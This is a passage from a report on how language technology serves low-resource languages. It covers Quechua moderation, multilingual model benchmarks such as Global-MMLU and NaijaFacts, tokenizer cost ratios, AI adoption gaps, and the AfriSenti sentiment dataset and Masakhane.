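The rules also fit Quechua badly. One company wrote them in English, translated them into Spanish and asked moderators to find Quechua equivalents. A moderator explained that hatred in Indigenous languages is often expressed in a whole phrase, while the company wanted a list of words. If no equivalent existed, moderators had to write a report explaining why a Quechua expression was as bad as a Spanish one. Some people took advantage of the weak coverage by posting in Quechua what they expected a platform to remove in Spanish. They could speak more freely, but the weak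 coverage also made it easier for others to abuse them.

In a follow-up study, *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently*, Thakur (2026) collected 28,625 comments on videos by six Quechua women with large followings on TikTok and YouTube. He fine-tuned XLM-R on English and Spanish posts to detect six kinds of abuse of women. The model flagged 15.3% of the comments, mostly as misogynistic threats. That category included many questions from strangers about where a woman lived.

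The classifier was not very accurate. Its macro-F1 on 1,233 test comments was 48, and even for threats, its best category of abuse, only 71% of its labels were correct. It found 81% of the real threats and wrongly flagged about 9.5% of the other comments. With the correction formula from the discussion of opinion measurement, the 12.5% of comments it labelled as threats become

(0.125 − 0.095) ÷ (0.81 − 0.095) = 0.04,

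or about 4%. This is a rough estimate, because the test comments came from other sources and the error rates may differ on these videos.

Thakur also made a more cautious count, using only Spanish and English comments and only labels in which the model was at least 70% confident. This lowered the share of abusive comments to 5.9%, but it excluded the 8,746 comments that were wholly or mostly in Quechua. He found violent and sexual comments in Quechua, but nobody knows how common they are, because the only practical way to search so many comments was to use a model that is unreliable in Quechua. The collection contained only comments that were still online, so he couldn't measure what share of abuse the platforms had removed.

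### LLMs as moderators

Some companies already use LLMs to moderate Quechua, according to Elswah and colleagues. An employee of one company said it sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish before reviewing them. Many of the language researchers they interviewed were surprised, because they did not think the technology was ready. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts working on harmful content in the same four languages, and argue in *Think Outside the Data* that the obstacles go beyond a shortage of data.

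Meta reported in May 2025 that LLMs were beginning to outperform human reviewers in some policy areas. This may also be true for Quechua if the reviewers are reading a bad translation. But an overall comparison is weak evidence about any one language, since a model could outperform reviewers in English and Spanish, which supply far more of the posts, and still miss most threats in Quechua.

Meta also announced in January 2025 that it would rely less on automated detection and more on user reports for less serious violations, saying that one to two of every ten removals might be mistakes. Fewer harmless posts should be removed as a result, including posts in languages its classifiers handle poorly. But moderation will also depend more on user reporting, which most of the Tamil speakers who had tried it found unhelpful.

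### What companies disclose

Large American platforms generally apply the same rules everywhere. Their staff told Elswah and colleagues that uniform rules treat users equally, work for billions of posts and make it harder for governments to demand special rules against their critics. The last reason is serious. TikTok adapts some rules to each region, and the researchers warn that local rules can suppress discussion of women's rights or homosexuality. But a company can keep one set of rules and still hire people who understand the languages in which it enforces them.

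It is hard to check whether companies employ moderators who read neglected languages. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. X's first report, in 2023, listed 2,294 for English, 81 for German and 52 for French. The requirement does not cover Tamil, Kiswahili, Quechua or Amharic, so a platform can comply without revealing whether anyone on its staff reads them.

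Elswah and colleagues want companies to tell users whether a person or a program moderated their post, which rule it broke, and whether the program was trained on the language of the post. A Tamil speaker whose post of a newspaper clipping was removed could then decide whether to challenge how the program classified the Tamil text or the rule it was enforcing.

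## Unequal quality, cost and use of language technology

People who speak neglected languages also use translation, voice assistants and chatbots, whose quality and price vary by language. Blasi and colleagues devised a single score for how well a technology serves the whole world. The score depends on how much weight is given to the number of speakers, which cannot be determined from data.

### Quality weighted by demand

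For each language, Blasi and colleagues divide a system's test score by the best possible score and call the result its utility, u. (Where a test has no usable maximum, they divide by the score of the best-served language.) They then estimate each language's share of demand from its number of speakers, n:

d = n^τ ÷ (the sum of n^τ for all languages).

The exponent τ (tau) can be anything from 0 to 1. At 1, demand is proportional to the number of speakers. At 0, every language counts equally, whether it has a billion speakers or ten. The overall score is

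M = d₁u₁ + d₂u₂ + …,

which is 1 if the technology works perfectly in every language.

Suppose languages A, B and C have 90 million, 9 million and 1 million speakers, and a translation system's utilities for them are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. At τ = 1, the score is 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.856. At τ = 0, it is the plain average of the three utilities, or 0.5.

The choice of τ also decides which language looks most urgent. Perfecting the system in one language would raise the score by d × (1 − u):

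| | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score now | 0.856 | 0.752 | 0.500 |
| Gain from perfecting A | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.033 |
| Gain from perfecting B | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| Gain from perfecting C | 0.009 | 0.067 | 0.300 |

Language A comes first if τ is above about 0.70, C if it is below about 0.27, and B, which has a fair number of speakers and a mediocre system, if it is in between. Blasi and colleagues found the same shift among real languages. Weighting languages by number of speakers puts Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish at the top, although current technology generally serves them well. An intermediate τ favours languages such as Amharic, Bambara and Yoruba, and weighting all languages equally favours very small ones such as Itelmen and Warlpiri.

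The measure treats every gap as equally easy to close, which is unlikely, since Mandarin has far more text to work with than Warlpiri. It also assumes that usefulness rises in proportion to test scores. A translation system with a utility of 0.5 might be good enough to convey the gist of a news story but dangerous for a medicine label. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that the real relationship may be more complicated. A language with no published test adds nothing to the score, so some of the low totals at τ = 0 come from missing tests rather than bad systems.

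A single utility score for each language can also hide differences among its speakers. In question answering, utility was about 10% lower for speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya.

### Frontier models on translated exams

Blasi and colleagues collected their scores in 2021, and the best models are much better now. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives recent results for its Claude models on Global-MMLU. This test is a 42-language version of MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score. Fable 5.2 is the most capable of the four models, and Haiku 5.5 is the smallest.

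| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On this exam, the best model does almost as well in Yoruba as in English. Two years earlier, *IrokoBench* (2024), a human-translated test in 16 African languages, found an average gap of about 45% between African and high-resource languages. The tests and languages differ, so comparing the results doesn't show exactly how much models have improved, but the improvement is clearly large.

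The gap between English and other languages is almost nine times as large for Haiku as for Fable. This matters because a company or charity serving people with little money will often choose a cheap model. Percentages of the English score also make the gap look smaller than it may feel to users. If a model answers 88% of questions correctly in English and reaches 87% of that score in another language, its error rate nearly doubles, from 12% to 23%. If a stronger model scores 94% in English and reaches 98.5% of that score in the other language, its error rate rises only from 6% to 7.4%.

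A multiple-choice exam tests whether a model can understand a question in Yoruba and find the answer, but not whether it can write good Yoruba, which may be harder. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) describes tests of older models in 14 African languages. Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but the models had noticeably more trouble translating from English or French into African languages.

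A translated English exam also keeps its original subject matter, so a model can do well without knowing much about the places where people speak the language. MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English, is a partial check. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% accuracy on MILU and 94.0% on Global-MMLU.

### Questions written by Nigerians

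Models score far lower on questions about Nigerian statistics. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 100 questions that native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated into English. The questions cover population and health, such as the national fertility rate, and the answers come from official statistics. The researchers also asked models the same questions about the United States and the United Kingdom, in all five languages, to see whether models fail because of the language or because they lack the facts.

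| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28% | 26% | 29% | 31% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 26% | 21% | 25% | 24% |
| Grok 4.6 | 29% | 23% | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15% | 17% | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17% | 14% | 7% | 2% | 2% |

No model answered a third of the questions about Nigeria correctly in any language, including English, while the three strongest scored between 66% and 79% in English on the American and British versions. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is a bigger problem than language. Letting the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language raised scores by an average of only 1.9 points for Yoruba and less for the others.

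Language still matters more than this conclusion suggests. Averaged over all eight models in the study, the scores were:

| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 49% | 20% |
| Yoruba | 27% | 28% | 11% |

The models gave 44% to 47% fewer correct answers when asked in Yoruba, whichever country the question was about. The drop is only 9 points for Nigeria because the models answered so few questions about it correctly to begin with. The experiment with English answers doesn't rule out a language problem either, since the models still had to interpret a question in Yoruba and connect it with a fact they had probably learned in English.

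The change of language lowered the strongest models' scores less than the average suggests. GPT-5.6 scored slightly higher in Igbo than in English, although with only 100 questions a difference of a few points could be chance. Mistral Large 3 lost almost all of its score. As on the translated exam, the penalty for using a low-resource language falls mainly on people who use weaker models.

Training on Nigerian languages did not supply the missing facts to N-ATLaS, a small model in the study. It was adapted with about 200,000 Igbo examples and a similar number in Hausa, but scored 6% in Igbo and 12% in Hausa. It scored only 15% in English, so it may have been too small to know many of the answers.

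The test covers a narrow kind of knowledge. The answers to 81 of the 100 questions about Nigeria come from the same survey report, so a model that had memorised that report would do very well. When the researchers wrote English questions about all 54 African countries, their best model scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics, but only 26% on statistics. Afolabi and colleagues also cite Afri-MCQA, a test of everyday African culture, in which language was a larger obstacle than lack of knowledge. The two results are compatible, because a language barrier can lower a model's score only on questions it could otherwise answer.

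A Nigerian health worker who asks one of these models for a national statistic is therefore likely to get a wrong figure in any language. The quality of medical advice is a separate question, which tests such as HealthBench are designed to measure using 5,000 conversations and criteria written by experts. Anthropic reports a single HealthBench score for Fable 5.1, 66.7%, so a Hausa speaker can't tell from it how good the model's advice would be in Hausa.

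Safety training and testing are also less extensive outside English and a few other major languages. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer et al., 2025) reports a large gap in safety performance.

### Why the same text takes more tokens

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it, and most tokenizers learn to do this from largely English text.

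The usual tokenization method, byte-pair encoding, starts from bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often. In English text, "t" and "h" join early, then "th" and "e", making "the" a single token. The process stops when the vocabulary is full, at about 200,000 tokens for OpenAI's newer tokenizer. Words from a language that was rare in the sample rarely get their own token, so the tokenizer builds them from short pieces. The script can increase the number of tokens further. An English letter takes one byte, but a letter in the Odia script of eastern India takes three, so a letter without its own token may take up to three tokens.

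Researchers measure the effect by running a tokenizer on the same sentences in two languages. For a language L, the ratio is

P = tokens needed in L ÷ tokens needed in English.

If P is 2, a request costs twice as much at the same price per token. A reply takes about twice as long to generate, because the model generates tokens one at a time. The context window, which limits how much text a model can handle at once, holds half as much.

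According to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same content, and Ahia and colleagues found that year that prices varied about tenfold. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) reports that even languages closely related to English could cost 50% more, and that charging by the character instead of by the token would not remove the inequality.

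Newer tokenizers have reduced the ratios for many languages, but not for all. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compares nine tokenizers on 2,009 professionally translated sentences. The table gives the ratio to English for OpenAI's older and newer tokenizers and for one from Sarvam, an Indian company.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and later | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
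| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

The ratio of Hindi to English tokens fell from almost five to about one and a half. The ratio for Santali, which has its own script, rose slightly. Sarvam's tokenizer needs only 1.81 times as many tokens for Santali as for English, so the high token counts on other tokenizers aren't an unavoidable result of the language or its script. Mizo uses the Latin alphabet but still needs almost twice as many tokens as English on every tokenizer, probably because there is so little Mizo text online.

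Many people in India type their languages in Latin letters. With GPT-4's tokenizer, this romanised text needed between a quarter and about half as many tokens as the same text in the native script. With the newer OpenAI tokenizer, the two versions need about the same number of tokens for most languages.

African languages show a similar spread. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, counted tokens per word with GPT-5's tokenizer and compared the results with English. The ratio was 1.35 for Hausa, 1.54 for Swahili, 1.85 for Yoruba and 2.26 for Zulu, but 7.36 for Amharic and 8.92 for Bambara in the N'Ko script. A context window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words or 14,000 Amharic ones. With Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer, the ratio for Amharic falls to 2.47, but the ratio for Bambara in N'Ko is still 8.73.

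Somide treats these ratios as the extra cost of the same content, which is only roughly right because languages use different numbers of words to say the same thing. A single Zulu word can express what takes several words in English. If a Zulu translation has 70% as many words as the English original, its real ratio is 2.26 × 0.7, or about 1.6. For a language that uses more words than English, the real ratio would be higher than Somide's.

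### What the extra tokens cost in practice

Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly bill, in rupees, for a customer-service chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations, using list prices from November 2026. They assumed that an English conversation has 800 tokens of input and 400 of output.

| Model | English | Marathi | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 9,400 | 17,100 | 47,300 |
| DeepSeek-flash | 6,800 | 20,400 | 37,900 |
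| Sarvam 105B | 3,600 | 5,000 | 5,100 |

Choosing a different model can more than offset the extra cost of using a language other than English. For example, an Odia chatbot costs less on Sarvam 105B than an English one on GPT-5 mini. But Arimbur and colleagues did not compare the quality of the answers, and few languages have a company like Sarvam building models for them.

The full ratio applies only to text in the user's language, and sentiment analysis with an LLM often uses an English instruction and a one-word English answer. Suppose the instruction takes 200 tokens and a typical English review takes 50. The same review in Odia takes about 250 tokens on OpenAI's newer tokenizer, five times as many, but the total rises only from 250 to 450. Labelling Odia reviews would therefore cost 1.8 times as much as labelling English ones. For a long conversation in Odia, the ratio is much closer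 to five.

Developers pay most of this cost at first. People who use a free chatbot do not pay for tokens, but they may reach a usage limit sooner or wait longer for an answer. A developer with a fixed budget may also decide to offer a service only in English or Hindi.

Splitting words into many tokens may also reduce accuracy. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports that, across ten models and 16 African languages, accuracy tended to be lower in languages with more tokens per word, by up to 18.5 percentage points for each additional token. However, the relationship was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons, and it doesn't establish that splitting is the cause. Languages with inefficient tokenization usually also have little training text, which would lower accuracy even with a perfect tokenizer. A better test would be to train two models on the same text with different tokenizers.

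### How much language affects AI use

In August 2026, the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* compared the number of people who speak each language with the number of web pages in it. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. Languages of low- and middle-income countries have too little text online for their number of speakers, even when they have hundreds of millions. The World Bank concludes that AI models often lack the accuracy and nuance to be useful where information is hardest to get. That may well be true, but the analysis measures text online, not how models perform. The Yoruba exam scores also show that a strong model can do a lot with a language that has little text.

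AI use is much lower in poor countries. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that in May 2025, people in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often per internet user as those in low-income countries. Counting only internet users removes one effect of poor connectivity, but not the effects of data prices or a lack of skills. In low-income countries, fewer than 5% of people had basic digital skills in 2023, and five gigabytes of mobile data costs more than 15% of an average person's budget. People who can't afford the data would not benefit from a better model of their language.

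In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Microsoft researchers Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of language from these other causes. They classified 147 countries and economies by dominant language and used Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI in each. In 2025, the average share was 9.9% where the dominant language was low-resource and 21.3% elsewhere.

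The two groups differ in more than language, so the researchers adjusted for income per person, access to electricity, internet access and age. Their main method gives more weight to comparison countries that resemble the low-resource group, such as a poor country with patchy internet and a well-resourced language, and little weight to countries like Germany. This adjustment shrank the gap from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1. If the model is right, use in the low-resource group would have been about 12% instead of 10% without the language disadvantage.

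Most of the raw gap seems to reflect wealth, infrastructure and age. The remaining 2 points still equal about a fifth of actual use in these countries, but the estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.8 points, and the interval just includes zero with two of the other three methods the researchers tried. After weighting, the comparison group provides only as much information as about 21 equally weighted countries.

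The classification is also crude. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Chad and Benin count as countries with a high-resource language, although many of their people speak mainly Lingala, Chadian Arabic, Fon or another language with much less text than French. Côte d'Ivoire, where French is also the official language, is in the low-resource group. If language barriers reduce AI use in Benin or Chad, they lower the comparison group's average, and the study underestimates the effect of language. But Misra and colleagues did not adjust for education or digital skills. If those are lower in the low-resource group even at the same income, the study attributes some of their effect to language.

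Other Microsoft publications give less detail on language as a barrier. The company's *AI Diffusion Report* lists Malawi and Laos among countries where AI use is low even after adjusting for income and internet access. *Global AI Adoption 2025* attributes South Korea's rise from 25th to 18th place partly to models' improved Korean, but also to government policy and popular new features. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* attributes some of the growth in South Korea, Thailand and Japan to better performance in Asian languages. These explanations are plausible, but several things changed at once, and all three countries have far more money and digital text than Malawi.

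Good support for a country's language does not guarantee high use of AI. In early 2026, 31.3% of working-age people in the United States used AI, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates. Misra and colleagues found no significant change in the language gap between 2024 and 2025, but their data predate the latest models. If low quality kept people away, use should now start to rise faster in countries such as Malawi than in equally poor countries whose main language AI already handled well.

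## Building sentiment data with speakers, and who pays for it

A language without labelled sentiment data can get some only if people who read it well label texts. The largest such project in Africa is AfriSenti, which contains 112,515 tweets in 14 languages, each labelled positive, neutral or negative. In *AfriSenti*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2023) describe how they made the dataset. Most of the difficulties arose before anyone labelled a tweet. More than half of the tweets are in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and come from the earlier *NaijaSenti* project. Most of the rest were new.

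### Finding the tweets

Researchers can search Twitter for tweets tagged as English, but of more than 2,000 African languages, only Amharic had such a tag. The team therefore searched by country, which in many places returned tweets in several languages. Tweets from Lagos were in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Pidgin and English.

To narrow the search, the researchers needed stopwords, which are words like "the" and "of" that turn up in almost any sentence. Few African languages had a published list, so the team ranked words by frequency in news and religious texts, removed those tied to the subject matter, such as "God", and kept the top 50 that were common in both. For Xitsonga, a language of South Africa and Mozambique, a method based on which words occur together worked better. Speakers of Algerian Arabic supplied search words, including the names of Algerian cities.

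Searching for stopwords brings in many neutral tweets, so the team also searched for words from sentiment lexicons. This produced a better balance of labels but probably made the test easier, because a tweet found by searching for "wonderful" is simpler to classify than one that expresses annoyance indirectly. The lexicon searches also mean that the share of positive tweets in AfriSenti doesn't reflect the share among tweets in general.

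Some searches still returned tweets in the wrong language, such as Tigrinya tweets for Amharic words. Existing software could identify Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya, but for Twi (spoken in Ghana) and Xitsonga, native speakers sorted 2,000 tweets by hand, and the researchers trained a language identification program on the results. The team finished collecting before Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, so repeating the work would now cost more.

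### Labels and disagreement

The annotators followed a short questionnaire by Mohammad that asks what kind of language the speaker is using. This deals with the earlier problem of whether to label an event or the writer's attitude to it. If a tweet was both positive and negative, they chose the stronger sentiment.

Three native speakers labelled each tweet in 11 of the languages, and the majority vote determined the final label. The researchers discarded tweets on which all three disagreed. In Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya, two people labelled each tweet and a third, more experienced person chose the final label. The team also released the individual labels for other researchers to study, since a majority vote can hide consistent differences in how people from different backgrounds label tweets.

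They measured agreement with a version of kappa that treats the three labels as equally likely by chance. If P is the share of pairs of labels that match,

κ = (P − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3).

Hausa had the highest kappa, 0.66, which means two annotators agreed about 77% of the time. Algerian Arabic had 0.41 (61%) and Oromo only 0.20 (47%).

Some of the disagreement comes from how people write. Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba use tone to distinguish words, but people rarely mark it online, so *baba* in a Hausa tweet can mean "dad" or "mum". One Igbo sentence can be an insult, roughly "Will you ever talk sensibly?", or a compliment on someone's occasional maturity, depending on intonation. If the writer leaves out the question mark, a reader may be unable to tell which is meant. In Twi, *tweaa* used to be an insult but has become a joke, so its label depends on the context and perhaps on the annotator's age.

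The Oromo problems were more practical. The team had trouble finding annotators, and those they found often lacked a computer or a reliable internet connection. They received training, but their labels were still poor. In Algerian Arabic the main difficulty was sarcasm, and two extra annotators labelled the disputed tweets. The team also removed offensive Algerian tweets to protect the annotators, but this left few examples for training a classifier on the insults that are common in political arguments there.

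### What the labelling cost

Muhammad and colleagues do not publish a total cost. They thank volunteer annotators, and part of their funding came from the Lacuna Fund, founded by the Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and Canada's International Development Research Centre.

The amount of work is easier to estimate. Three labels for each of 98,138 tweets and two for each of the other 14,377 make about 323,000 labels. At 15 seconds each, that is about 1,350 hours, or eight months of full-time work for one person. This leaves out the discarded tweets, the language sorting, the training and the final decisions on Ethiopian tweets. Even several times that much work would be small for a funded project, and finding enough suitable people in 14 languages is probably harder than paying them.

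The data is free for research, but its creators forbid commercial use and use by governments without their approval, because a government could use sentiment analysis to suppress dissent. A health ministry would need permission to train a program on the Hausa tweets to track attitudes to vaccines.

### The competition

*SemEval-2023 Task 12* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers used the data for a competition. There were 213 registered participants, and 44 teams submitted systems. The scores are F1, weighted by how common each label is, and the baseline is the organisers' own best model.

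| Task | Baseline | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| 12 languages, one at a time | 67.2 | 71.3 |
| The same 12 languages together | 71.2 | 75.1 |
| Oromo and Tigrinya, with no labelled training data in either | 57.9 | 58.2 |

NLNDE, a team from the German company Bosch, won the first two tasks. Its name stands for "Neither Language Nor Domain Experts". The team started with AfroXLMR, a multilingual model already adapted to African languages. They trained it further on unlabelled text in each language, then on the competition tweets without their labels, and finally on the tweets with their labels. Evidently, people who can't read Hausa can build a good Hausa classifier, as long as Hausa speakers have labelled the data first.

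The team's scores varied a good deal between languages:

| Language | Training tweets | Agreement (κ) | NLNDE's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 14,173 | 0.66 | 82.6 |
| Igbo | 10,193 | 0.61 | 83.0 |
| Yoruba | 8,523 | 0.65 | 80.0 |
| Amharic | 5,985 | 0.47 | 64.0 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 5,584 | 0.62 | 64.8 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,303 | 0.43 | 72.6 |
| Algerian Arabic | 1,652 | 0.41 | 70.0 |
| Xitsonga | 805 | 0.50 | 60.7 |

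The three languages with the most training data have the highest scores, and Xitsonga, with the least, has the lowest. The languages in between show no clear pattern. Algerian Arabic scored higher than Moroccan Arabic despite having less than a third of the tweets and much lower annotator agreement. The data for the top three also came from the same earlier project, so its methods may explain part of their advantage. More labels probably help, but a team can't assume that doubling its data will bring a language up to the level of Hausa.

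### What speakers' labels add

AfriSenti did not test transfer from English, but the word-list experiments by Koto and colleagues allow a rough comparison. In those experiments, the large version of XLM-R averaged 37 on 15 African datasets after training on English sentences. In AfriSenti, the same model averaged 63 across 12 languages when it trained on tweets in the language of the test. The 26-point gap is approximate because the two sets of languages are not quite the same. But random guessing scores about 34 on this kind of test, so the model had learned very little from the English sentences.

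Labels in another African language can be much more useful. Muhammad and colleagues trained AfroXLMR on one language at a time and tested it on Oromo and Tigrinya:

| Training language | Oromo | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 47.1 | 68.6 |
| Amharic | 46.5 | 62.6 |
| Yoruba | 39.2 | 67.1 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 28.7 | 21.5 |
| Twi | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| All 12 together | 42.0 | 66.4 |

Hausa has the most training tweets and belongs to the same language family as both test languages, which may explain why it came first. Yoruba's success with Tigrinya is puzzling because the two languages are unrelated and use different scripts. Muhammad and colleagues do not explain why the scores for Twi are far below random guessing, but the model probably gave almost every tweet the same label. Anyone who plans to borrow data from another language should therefore try several languages, and needs a labelled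 test set to find out which works.

The Tigrinya scores are close to what some languages reached with their own training data. Oromo annotators agreed on only 47% of tweets, so a score of 47 on their labels may be nearly as high as the labels allow, even though it looks poor next to the Tigrinya results.

Unlabelled text matters too. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2023) won the task without training data. In *UCAS-IIE-NLP at SemEval-2023 Task 12*, they report a score of 39.9 on Oromo and Tigrinya with a standard XLM-R and 56.1 with AfroXLMR, which had been further trained on unlabelled text in African languages. Adding sentiment lexicons and their other changes raised the score to 58.9. Part of the gain from switching models is due to size, because the XLM-R was small and the AfroXLMR large. About four-fifths of that gain came from Tigrinya. AfroXLMR had not been adapted to Tigrinya, but it had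 been adapted to Amharic, a close relative with the same script.

### Masakhane and participatory research

Many of AfriSenti's 27 authors belong to Masakhane, a network of African researchers that began in 2019. Its best-known early paper, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto et al., 2020), divides the work of building a translation system into roles. Content creators write original text, translators translate it, and curators turn the result into a dataset. Language technologists then train a model, and evaluators judge its output. One person can take several roles, and nobody needs a degree in the subject. Newcomers could adapt a shared program that ran in a web browser to train a model for their own language.

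Masakhane began with volunteers and produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, with human evaluation for about a third of them. Its members then built tests for recognising names in text, followed by AfriSenti, and later helped to make the emotion collection BRIGHTER. In 2025, Google announced a $3 million grant to the Masakhane Research Foundation for work on more than 40 languages.

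Marivate, who works in the same research community, argues that Masakhane showed that native speakers are technically necessary at every stage. Nobody has tested this by building the same dataset with and without them, but the AfriSenti team could hardly have found its Algerian or Xitsonga tweets, let alone labelled them, without speakers. Marivate also warns that the number of people with the right skills is growing much more slowly than demand for their work. Checking a chatbot's answer for accuracy and tact takes more time and knowledge than marking a tweet as negative, and the same few multilingual academics often do it, sometimes unpaid.

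AI4Bharat, a research laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, is more centralised. It has permanent staff and one country's languages to cover, and in 2022 the philanthropists Nandan and Rohini Nilekani gave it 360 million rupees (then about $4.5 million). It can commission data on a scale volunteers would find hard to match. Its sentiment test consists of product reviews that people translated from English into about a dozen Indian languages. Because every language has the same reviews, scores are easier to compare across languages than in AfriSenti, where the Hausa and Twi tweets are about different things. But translated reviews contain little of the slang, informal spelling and code-switching of real posts.

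AmericasNLP is a series of research workshops on the Indigenous languages of the Americas. Its first competition, in 2021, was to translate Spanish into ten of these languages, including Quechua, Guarani and Nahuatl, and translation has remained the workshops' main subject. Collecting sentiment data from social media, as AfriSenti did, would be harder for many of these languages because they have far fewer speakers there than Hausa does.

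By Marivate's count, fewer than 80 of Africa's 2,144 languages (under 4%) appear in any NLP benchmark. Benchmarks for the Americas cover fewer than 25 of over 1,000 Indigenous languages (under 2.5%), and a leading benchmark for South Asia covers 29 of roughly 800 languages (about 3.6%).

### Languages that people mainly speak

A collection of tweets leaves out anyone who doesn't write in their own language. Many people went to school in English or French and type in that language, even if they speak Twi or Wolof all day. Occhini and colleagues class 4,772 of the 6,003 languages they studied as local, which mostly means that people use them at home and in the community but schools and publishers do not. Researchers may find little text to collect in these languages because, in many cases, people have written very little.

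Speech would also preserve information that writing loses. A listener can hear from the intonation whether the Igbo sentence is an insult or a compliment. However, many systems transcribe speech and then classify the text, which removes the intonation. To use it, a program would have to learn from recordings with sentiment labels, which are even scarcer than labelled tweets.

Speech systems also need data, and it takes more work to produce. AI4Bharat's 2024 collection, *IndicVoices*, had 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 people in 22 Indian languages, but AI4Bharat had transcribed only 1,639 of those hours, or 22%. Transcription also requires an agreed spelling. Liu and colleagues described an imagined "Coyote" community with eight competing spellings, which would find recording easy but transcription very slow.

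Marivate's figures suggest that at least 150 African languages have some speech recognition, about twice as many as appear in text benchmarks, though the systems may be poor. Their training data matters too. Google's Project Vaani, which records speech across India, asks people to describe pictures. This captures accents and vocabulary well, but someone describing a picture of a market has little reason to express a complaint.

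### Which languages should come first

Developers have sometimes chosen which languages to support based on their own tastes. Occhini and colleagues note that Microsoft released a translation system for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, in May 2013, when Igbo and Somali had none. CEPA's *AI has a language problem* argues that markets are unlikely to solve the problem, and that governments need clear criteria for deciding which investments in which languages would help the most people.

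Occhini and colleagues offer a partial answer with EQUATE, an index of how ready each of 6,003 languages is for language technology. It combines 29 features in three groups:

- AI resources, such as the amount of web text, existing models, dictionaries, a Bible translation and a digital keyboard.
- Social and economic conditions, such as official status, number of speakers, literacy, income and the distance to the nearest university.
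- Digital infrastructure, such as phones, home internet and connection speed.

Most features are put on a scale from 0.01 to 1. If x₁, x₂ and so on are a language's values in one group, and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, which add up to 1, the group's score is

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × …

The overall score is the cube root of the three group scores multiplied together:

S = (G₁ × G₂ × G₃)^(1/3).

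For yes-or-no features, such as whether a Bible translation exists, a "no" multiplies the result by 1 minus the feature's weight.

Suppose a language scores 0.2 for AI resources, 0.6 for social conditions and 0.7 for infrastructure. Its total is 0.44, a little below the ordinary average of 0.50. If it had no AI resources and scored 0.01 on them, its total would fall to 0.16, although the average would still be 0.44. Languages with no serious weakness therefore do much better under this formula. If the language had its original scores but lacked a yes-or-no feature with a weight of 0.1, its total would drop from 0.44 to 0.39.

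The weights come from two surveys in which experts ranked the features. Specialists in multilingual technology ranked the amount of web text first among AI resources. Specialists in technology adoption ranked phones first among infrastructure features and official status first among social conditions, just ahead of the number of speakers. The paper reports these rankings but not the numerical weights.

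The index lists more than a thousand languages that AI serves poorly but that have enough material to build on. Of these, 597, mostly in Africa and Asia, have fewer than three models or other tools. It also lists languages, such as Moroccan Arabic and Hakka Chinese, that have little digital text but whose speakers have good infrastructure. Occhini and colleagues suggest that developers neglect these two because they prefer the standard languages, Modern Standard Arabic and Mandarin. However, their figure of 80 million Hakka speakers is nearly twice the usual estimate.

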